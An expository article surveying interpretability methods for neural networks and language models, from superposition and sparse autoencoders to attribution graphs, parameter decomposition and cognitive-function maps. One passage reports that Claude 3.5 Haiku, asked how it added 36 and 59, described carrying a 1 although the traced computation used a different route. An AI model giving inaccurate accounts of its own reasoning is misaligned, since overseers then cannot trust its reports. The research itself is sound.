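The tanh mechanism also illustrates the problem with ablating nodes by setting their activity to zero. Before the stimulus arrives, the high activity of the irrelevant nodes balances the low activity of the relevant ones, which keeps the output at zero. Ablating the irrelevant nodes this way could upset the balance, even though they carry no useful information about the stimulus.

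In Langdon and Engel's task, the context cue disappears before the stimulus arrives, so the network has to retain it. The context nodes therefore both store the instruction and filter the evidence. A psychologist might call the storage working memory and the filtering part of decision-making. Silencing a context node would disrupt both. Weakening only its connections to the irrelevant nodes could disrupt the filtering but leave the memory intact. So two functions can share a part but depend on different connections, and an experimenter who only deletes subspaces would miss this.

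The method still uses labels, since Langdon and Engel chose eight nodes for the circuit and identified each by its input or output. To check that the task alone hadn't determined the result, they shuffled the large network's activity across trial types and refitted the circuit. The new circuits still did the task, but their connections varied much more than those of circuits fitted to the real activity. The circuits fitted to 200 trained networks fell into three groups that differed in detail, but all of them inhibited irrelevant evidence.

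They also fitted the model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the same task, and again found suppression of irrelevant evidence. The suppression was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes, as the mechanism predicts. But the circuit's directions accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's, and nobody tested the prediction by altering the connections in the monkeys' brains.

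Even in an artificial network, a small circuit can explain most of the activity but leave out connections that matter for accuracy. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that the dominant low-dimensional activity in trained networks affected behavior, but that identifying it wasn't enough to find the circuit elements with the greatest influence on performance.

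## Taking language models apart into features and circuits

Saha and colleagues named two functions and then searched for a division between them. A language model can do so many things that nobody has a complete list, so most researchers instead divide the model into parts first and then try to find out what each part does.

### Layers, heads and neurons

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies an activation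 function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP's neurons are the values between the two matrices.

Layers are too large to be useful parts, because the same layer contributes to grammar, facts and arithmetic. Attention heads are smaller, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that both heads and whole MLPs play many unrelated roles.

Neurons looked more promising because some seemed to form sensible circuits. *Zoom In* (2020), for example, described curve detectors in an image-recognition network that fed into a circle detector. But Google DeepMind had reported in 2018 that neurons with an obvious meaning, such as "cat neurons", were no more important to a network than confusing ones. Many neurons are also *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.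 According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the problem lay in how the neurons were described, not in the neurons themselves. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, which also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. Using newer AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his preliminary estimate that in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. thezvi also warns that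 the 1.7% and the 90% aren't directly comparable.

The V-shape label is an improvement because it can also be used to predict what the neuron should ignore. The neuron responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face. Other examples are less convincing. One neuron supposedly began by detecting the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". That may explain how the neuron got its meanings, but it doesn't give them anything in common. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Klein had a similar complaint about the label "sensorimotor integration" for a brain region.

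### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network linearly representing more features than its activity has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in French, together with the direction in activity space that represents it. But units can be polysemantic without superposition. In the network that stored $a$ and $b$ along diagonal directions, both units were polysemantic even though the network represented only two quantities in two dimensions.

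Three features can also fit into two dimensions, for example as directions $\mathbf{d}_1$, $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. The network's activity is then the sum of the directions for whichever features are present. Any two directions have a dot product of −0.5.

- If only the first feature is present, the activity is $\mathbf{d}_1$, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, exactly the right answer.
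- If the first two features are present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength.
- If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the activity is zero.

Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at a time. This suits language, since most sentences don't involve any particular feature, such as Texas or rhyme. The interference is also much weaker in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a huge number of directions can be nearly perpendicular.

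But superposition makes ablation harder. Deleting the direction $\mathbf{d}_1$ removes the first feature but also lowers the readout of the second from 1 to 0.75. The linear maps that Saha and colleagues used can't prevent this, because a two-dimensional space can't have three independent coordinates. An experimenter has to detect whether the first feature is present and subtract $\mathbf{d}_1$ only when it is, which requires a nonlinear step.

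### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* provides such a detector. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* proposed the method as a way to find features in superposition. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activity $\mathbf{x}$ at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They then train the autoencoder, a separate small network, to turn $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of feature activities $\mathbf{f}$ and to turn that list back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

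$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}.$$

In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features at zero for any given token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Its length is fixed at 1 because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. The result is a dictionary of directions and, for each token, a short list of the active ones. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

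In the three-feature example, an autoencoder that encodes and decodes with $\mathbf{d}_1$, $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3$ turns the activity $\mathbf{d}_1$ into (1, 0, 0) and reconstructs it perfectly.

The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose a model represents a poodle by adding a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "poodle" direction, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with those two features gets a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activity with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room, training will favor the combined feature, and the "dog" feature won't activate for poodles even though it responds to other dogs. Researchers call this *absorption*. In the related problem of *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with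 several narrower ones.

These problems can make an ablation misleading. If experimenters removed the "dog" feature and the model still treated poodles as dogs, they might wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of dogs. Williams and colleagues point out that the number of features and how specific they are depend on the experimenter's settings, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results.

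The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. A property that rarely occurs in that text adds little to the average error, so the autoencoder may never develop a feature for it. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that are easy to label, so a clear label doesn't prove that the language model learned the feature.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

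A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how some features produce others. To trace that, Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. It has sparse features like an autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts what the model's MLPs will output. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ is the list of feature activities at layer $k$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

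$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}.$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and the real output, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. This penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it approximates the number of active features better than an L1 penalty does.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. In a test with an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

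To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model in two ways. They add *error nodes*, constants that make up the difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, and they fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then matches the original's output exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models produce the output in the same way.

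The *attribution graph* for the prompt shows how the active features, the input tokens and the error nodes affect each other and the output. The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them. A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2 to the next feature's input. That input is the sum of all incoming arrows.

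Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the weakest ones. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behavior. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The error nodes have no incoming arrows, so nothing in the graph explains them. The graph also shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they attended to those tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "small". The features for "opposite" seemed to have an important effect on the answer by changing where heads attended, which the graph did not show.

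### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In one of their clearest examples, the model correctly completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

The graph contains two main paths. One computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The other path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for adding numbers of roughly those sizes, which activates "the sum is near 92". Together, the paths determine the answer, because if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

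This procedure never carries a 1, because the estimate already covers the tens. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model presumably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic, and learned to do the sum in a different way.

The feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Before the activation function, a feature's input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, or $p(x)+q(y)$, and for simplicity suppose the feature is active whenever this is positive. Now suppose one feature could detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so $p(1)+q(4)$ and $p(2)+q(3)$ would both be positive. Their total would also be positive,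 but that total is the same as

$$[\,p(1)+q(3)\,] + [\,p(2)+q(4)\,].$$

At least one of these brackets must be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Detecting a sum therefore takes an intermediate step. The same limit applies to the model's neurons and to the transcoder's features, so some of the structure in the graph may come from the transcoder.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Reversing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers suppressed the estimate without affecting the last-digit path. This is a double dissociation within a single task, but neither computation would appear on a list of cognitive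 functions.

Other results matched the predictions less well. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The interventions also have weaknesses. A feature's activity is normally zero or positive, so reversing it may activate the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described. Some effects on other features match the graph automatically because the experimenters hold part of the network fixed. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final answer, such as the change from 95 to 98.

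The published examples are also the ones where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

Autoencoders and transcoders are new networks that imitate parts of the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, see this as a problem, because it is hard to relate the imitation to the weights that do the work. Their method is a form of *parameter decomposition*, which divides the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

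$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}.$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets each component $c$ as measuring how much of the direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ is present in the input and writing that amount of $\mathbf{u}_c$ to the output. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same matrix. A matrix that copies two inputs unchanged, for example, can be divided in at least these two ways:

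$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To choose between them, Bushnaq and colleagues train the components to meet four conditions:

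- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- The network gives the same output when an experimenter removes any combination of the components that an input doesn't need.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

In the example, the second condition makes the choice of division depend on the inputs. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first division needs only one component at a time and the second needs both. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. The same weights can therefore have different parts depending on the data researchers use to find those parts.

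The third condition discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method split one mechanism into two full copies, one for poodles and one for terriers. The terrier copy would count as unnecessary for a poodle, but leaving it in would double the output, so the split would fail the test. An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), removed unneeded components at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the partial removals that do the most damage, which makes the test much harder to pass.

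Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and showed less splitting. In the attention layers, they typically spanned several heads. One pair, for instance, detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". This spread across heads is good evidence against treating single heads as the natural parts of attention. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing components by hand.

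### Circuits that share parts

A decomposition is more useful if its parts turn up in more than one task. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 meets this standard unusually well. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and probably lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

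This is much better evidence for the label "adds numbers ending in 6 and 9" than the arithmetic prompt alone, because the label correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on a different task. The model can also use the result of such features in different ways. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9, but they also activate later features that multiply 9 by 3. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

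Earlier studies looked for the same kind of reuse among attention heads. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium uses similar circuits for two tasks that look quite different: working out who receives an object in a sentence that names two people, and giving the color of an object from a list of colored objects. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same. The model was right only 49.6% of the time on the color task, where part of the shared circuit didn't work as it did in the names task. Adjusting four heads to behave as they did in the names task raised accuracy on the color task to 93.7%.

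The repair is stronger evidence of a shared computation than the overlap in heads, because Merullo and colleagues used their understanding of one task to predict what would fix the other. Heads are large parts that do many jobs, so two circuits can share a head without sharing a computation, just as two tasks can activate the same voxel. The effects of Li and Subramani's ablations of whole heads and layers were barely task-specific, which shows that an overlap in heads may mean little.

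Shared parts also make a model harder to edit. In *Understanding Circuits in Large Language Models*, Blackwell summarizes a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B use the same small circuit to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. That circuit also affects how the models solve simple math word problems, so changing it to improve one ability could damage the others.

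Models also reuse features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active in the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Features at the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle overlapped more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. In prompts asking for the opposite of "small", replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from another prompt produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. But the replacement features had to be about four times their normal strength, so they probably aren't the whole mechanism.

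Lindsey and colleagues regard their estimates of reuse as a lower bound, because the transcoder may split one mechanism into two features, one for each setting, so that the model seems to have two mechanisms. Measurements based on finely split features therefore tend to underestimate sharing, while those based on coarse parts such as heads tend to overestimate it.

### Several circuits for one behavior

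Researchers usually judge a circuit by two ablations. In the first, they remove everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

Here $m$ might be the model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents", and "nothing" means that every part under study has been replaced by its average activity. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit 3.6 and nothing 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The second ablation removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If much of the behavior remains, the circuit is incomplete. This test can detect that a network has two copies of a mechanism when the circuit includes only one, since removing that copy leaves the other working.

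Circuits made of different parts can pass both tests for the same behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features on the same grammar tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the neuron circuits were as small as the autoencoder ones.

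Earlier researchers had thought that neuron circuits were much larger than circuits of autoencoder features, partly because they used the outputs of the MLPs rather than the neurons between each MLP's two matrices. Using those neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The apparent advantage of autoencoders had come largely from what they were compared with.

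Arora and colleagues also repeated another of Anthropic's examples. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons that mattered for a similar question and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other state capitals, but changing the "state" group never changed its top answer.

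Analyses of two different models, using two kinds of parts, found the same two steps, so the steps are more trustworthy than either list of parts. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons and ignored the other 234, so the two results are not fully independent.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied the problem more systematically in 2025, using networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, one circuit could have several interpretations, and one algorithm could match different parts of a network. Language models are too large for such a search, so researchers who find one good circuit usually can't tell how many others there are. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*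 reports that teams who mapped the features of the same model got different results.

Stricter tests could reduce the number of acceptable explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues attempt this by searching for the most damaging removals, and they consider components that meet all their conditions strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They compare it to an organism, which biologists can divide into organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. The two views are partly compatible, because a test can rule out many bad decompositions and still leave more than one. In the matrix example, each division was correct for the right data.

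On the tested addition prompts, some features of Claude 3.5 Haiku affect the last digit of the answer and others affect its approximate size, and researchers can disrupt each set without much effect on the other. The evidence doesn't show that these are the only paths to the answer or that the model adds longer numbers in the same way. A different set of parts might also describe the process equally well.

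A single description that correctly predicts what an intervention will do is enough for someone who wants to change the last digit, but ruling out a dangerous behavior requires knowing that nothing is missing. Nanda points out that even if each of Cammarata's neurons has a clear meaning, several could do something together that none of their labels suggests. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say their method would very probably miss important computations in a safety audit.

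The laboratories have changed their plans in response. Lindsey and colleagues called cross-layer transcoders a stepping stone and expected to replace them. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now tests its work on measurable tasks related to safety problems in current models. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single method will replace the others. He expects researchers to divide the residual stream into subspaces of several dimensions, use parameter decomposition for attention, and study MLPs more or less as they are, since their activity is already fairly sparse. A full account of how a model adds two numbers might then combine three kinds of parts, and the number of parts would depend on the method used at each step.

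## Giving cognitive labels to parts of language models

A list of millions of features, like the one Lindsey and colleagues worked with, is little help in understanding how a model's abilities fit together. Some researchers therefore sort a model's parts into a few hundred groups at most and name the groups after mental abilities, much as neuroscientists assign functions to areas of the cortex. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such a map in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, starting from the abilities that AI researchers already write about.

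### How NeuroCogMap divides a model

Sun and colleagues collected 5,683 papers on language models from major AI conferences. They listed the capabilities discussed in the papers and merged near-synonyms, which left 45, such as causal reasoning, verification and information retrieval. They linked each capability to the datasets that researchers had used to test it.

Sun and colleagues ran these datasets through three models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the activity of sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions that are each active in only a small share of text. Most of the analysis was of Gemma2-2B, where the autoencoders had 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. The researchers averaged each feature's activity over each sentence of the answers.

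They discarded features that were almost never active, and also those that responded to nearly everything. If $x$ is a feature's list of activities across sentences, its selectivity is

$$G(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(|x|)^2}{\text{mean}(x^2)}.$$

A feature equally active in every sentence scores 0, and one active in only one sentence out of ten scores 0.9. In Gemma2-2B, the researchers kept the more selective half of the features.

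A clustering algorithm then grouped features that responded to the same sentences. Sun and colleagues call each group a *parcel*, after the parcels into which neuroscientists divide the cortex. The cost of putting feature $j$ in parcel $p$ was

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{z}_j, \boldsymbol{\mu}_p) + 0.01 \times (\text{average distance in layers}),$$

where $\mathbf{z}_j$ summarizes the feature's responses and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_p$ is the average for the parcel. The last term makes it slightly harder for a parcel to combine distant layers. A feature ten layers away from all the others in a parcel adds 0.1 to the cost, so a parcel can still span much of the model if its features respond alike.

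The algorithm needs to know in advance how many parcels to make. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 up to 300 and scored each result:

$$C = 0.4 \times \text{cluster quality} + 0.3 \times \text{description quality} + 0.3 \times (1 - \text{redundancy}).$$

The score peaked at 0.771, with 270 parcels. Only the first of its three terms comes from the features' activity alone. The other two depend on how highly a language model rated the parcels' written descriptions and how often it judged two descriptions to be about the same function. The peak at 270 therefore partly reflects how many groups a language model could describe well without repeating itself. It is also close to the largest number of parcels that Sun and colleagues tried.

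GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated a name and a description of 100 to 200 words for each parcel. Its input was the parcel's main keywords, a summary of which datasets activated the parcel, and the 50 examples with the highest activity. The names include "Country Identification", "Contradiction Analysis" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation".

### Testing the names and the links

To check that parcels were coherent, Sun and colleagues took the ten texts that activated each parcel most and measured how similar they were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.638 within parcels and 0.433 between them. The published test statistic is the highest possible for 270 parcels, so similarity was higher within than between for every parcel. This is good evidence against random grouping. However, features that respond to the same dataset tend to end up in the same parcel, and texts from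 one dataset are usually alike, so parcels based only on topic would also pass this test.

A harder test involved 40 datasets that were not used to build the map. GPT-OSS-20B read the descriptions and predicted which parcels each new example would activate. Its predictions matched the real rankings better than predictions based on random clusters, single neurons or keywords alone. The descriptions therefore contain information about when a parcel is active, though not necessarily about what it does.

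To find out what parcels do, Sun and colleagues *steered* the model by adding the directions of all the features in a parcel to the model's activity. They counted an intervention as a success if the model's answer became more similar to the parcel's description. When they tried several steering strengths, they kept the best score for each example, and left out examples in which the answer didn't change. This is a lenient standard. If steering changed answers at random, and each of four strengths had an even chance of moving the answer toward the description, at least one would succeed 94% of the time.

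They linked parcels to the 45 capabilities with a score. Half of the score combined how active a parcel was on a capability's datasets with how much steering the parcel changed the probability of the correct answers. The other half was the similarity between the written descriptions of the parcel and the capability. Suppressing the parcels with the strongest links lowered the probability of correct answers significantly more than suppressing unrelated parcels. This result is partly circular, because the effects of steering had already helped to determine which links were strong.

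Sun and colleagues also "suppressed" features in an unusual way, by subtracting each feature's highest observed activity from the model at every token, whether or not the feature was active. Ordinary ablation of an inactive feature would do nothing. This subtraction pushes the model in the direction opposite to the feature, possibly into states that no normal text produces, which Grant and colleagues warned about.

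To compare models, Sun and colleagues matched parcels with similar descriptions, weighting a measure of text similarity at 40% and GPT-OSS-20B's judgment at 60%. They then predicted a parcel's activity in one model from its partner's activity in another. Predictions were much more accurate for matched parcels than for random pairs across all three models. Since the matching didn't use activity, this is evidence that the models respond to similar groups of texts. GPT-OSS-20B also judged matched parcels to have the same or partly the same function more often than random pairs, but its own judgments of similarity had helped choose the matches.

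### Matching skills to weights

Other studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether a model's parts match psychologists' categories. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, started from 53 skills in four categories: memory (including working memory), executive function (including decision-making), language and social cognition. They gave GPT-3.5 up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and had it list the skills each question required.

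The parts were whole weight matrices in three related models, Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. For each dataset, Bhandari and colleagues pruned the weights that mattered least and recorded what fraction of each matrix survived. They combined the two sets of results to link skills to matrices:

$$\text{link}(\text{skill}, \text{matrix}) = \sum_{\text{datasets}} (\text{questions needing the skill}) \times (\text{importance of the matrix}).$$

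They then grouped skills that had similar links, but the groups bore almost no relation to the four categories. Agreement on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance, was between about −0.05 and 0.08 in every model and at every level of pruning.

In a second test, Bhandari and colleagues retrained only the matrices associated with the skills that a dataset needed. Accuracy was no better than after retraining the same number of randomly chosen matrices, and retraining all the matrices worked best. They conclude that the models spread skills widely instead of localizing them as the human brain does.

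The formula is a reason to doubt this conclusion. If GPT-3.5 assigned "working memory" and "reasoning" to exactly the same questions, the formula would link both skills to every matrix identically, however Llama worked. The grouping of skills may therefore reflect how GPT-3.5 labeled the questions more than how Llama is organized. The retraining test is also weaker than it sounds, because the "random" matrices were of the same type as the selected ones and only one or two layers away. Finally, a whole weight matrix is so large that it could contain many specialized neurons without being specialized itself.

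### Language and reasoning

In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for much smaller parts with a *localizer*, a comparison that neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas. They selected the units whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of nonwords (described in Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025). These units predicted human brain activity better than random units. Setting their activity to zero significantly impaired performance on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

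Hanna and colleagues don't accept that this establishes a language network. Some units in language models have activities up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding these activities can ruin a model's performance. A localizer might select such units because their activities differ between conditions by a large absolute amount, and setting them to zero would then damage much more than language. A statistical test that divides each difference by its variability would reduce this bias, since a unit's overall scale would cancel out. However, setting any remaining large units to zero could still cause this wider damage.

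Hanna and colleagues instead compared circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. Five *formal* tasks tested the rules of a language, such as subject-verb agreement. Five *functional* tasks tested the use of language to reason or recall facts, such as naming a country's capital. Each circuit was the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on a task.

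They compared circuits in two ways. *Overlap* is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. *Cross-task faithfulness* is how much of the model's performance on one task survives when only the other task's circuit is working normally. The medians were:

| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

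If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.11 means they share about 20, and 0.15 means they share about 26. The circuits for two grammar tasks therefore had little more in common than those for a grammar task and a reasoning task. In the human brain, by contrast, the same language areas respond to both syntax and word meaning. Cross-task faithfulness gives some support to the formal–functional division, because circuits did better on tasks from their own group. Even on those tasks, though, they recovered little of the performance.

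Much of the overlap between circuits came from the MLPs, since every circuit included all of them. These MLPs were spread across all the layers, so the overlap wasn't just in an early stage of processing the input.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* conflicts most sharply with both studies. It tested six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers estimated which neurons carried the difference between the paired problems and selected the top 0.1%.

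These sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain names, gave groups that closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The researchers then replaced the selected neurons' activity with their activity on the other problem in the pair. The average falls in accuracy on other tasks were:

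| Neurons selected for | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language and formal reasoning therefore show a clear double dissociation. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the clustering, since physical problems mention materials and social ones mention feelings. But the finer divisions seem to depend on being able to do the tasks, because GPT-2, an older model that can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning problems, separated only language from the rest.

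The studies that reported indices of 0.78 and near zero compared different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Bhandari and colleagues grouped skills by whole weight matrices, using labels from GPT-3.5, while the 46-task study grouped tasks by small sets of neurons. Li and Subramani similarly found that sets of neurons were much more specific to tasks than sets of whole components. The conflict with Hanna and colleagues' results is harder to resolve. Their circuits had to preserve most of a model's performance, so they included parts that every task needs, and their models were also smaller. Applying both methods to the same tasks in the same models would show whether size or method matters more.

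### Where the labels come in

The choice of datasets builds people's categories into NeuroCogMap before any clustering. Suppose the collection contains a geography quiz with one-word answers and a set of moral dilemmas with long ones. A feature for place names and a feature for short answers will respond to the same texts, so the algorithm will put them in one parcel. Adding long essays about geography would separate them. Sun and colleagues checked that their parcels were stable under 16 settings of the clustering procedure, but they used the same datasets each time.

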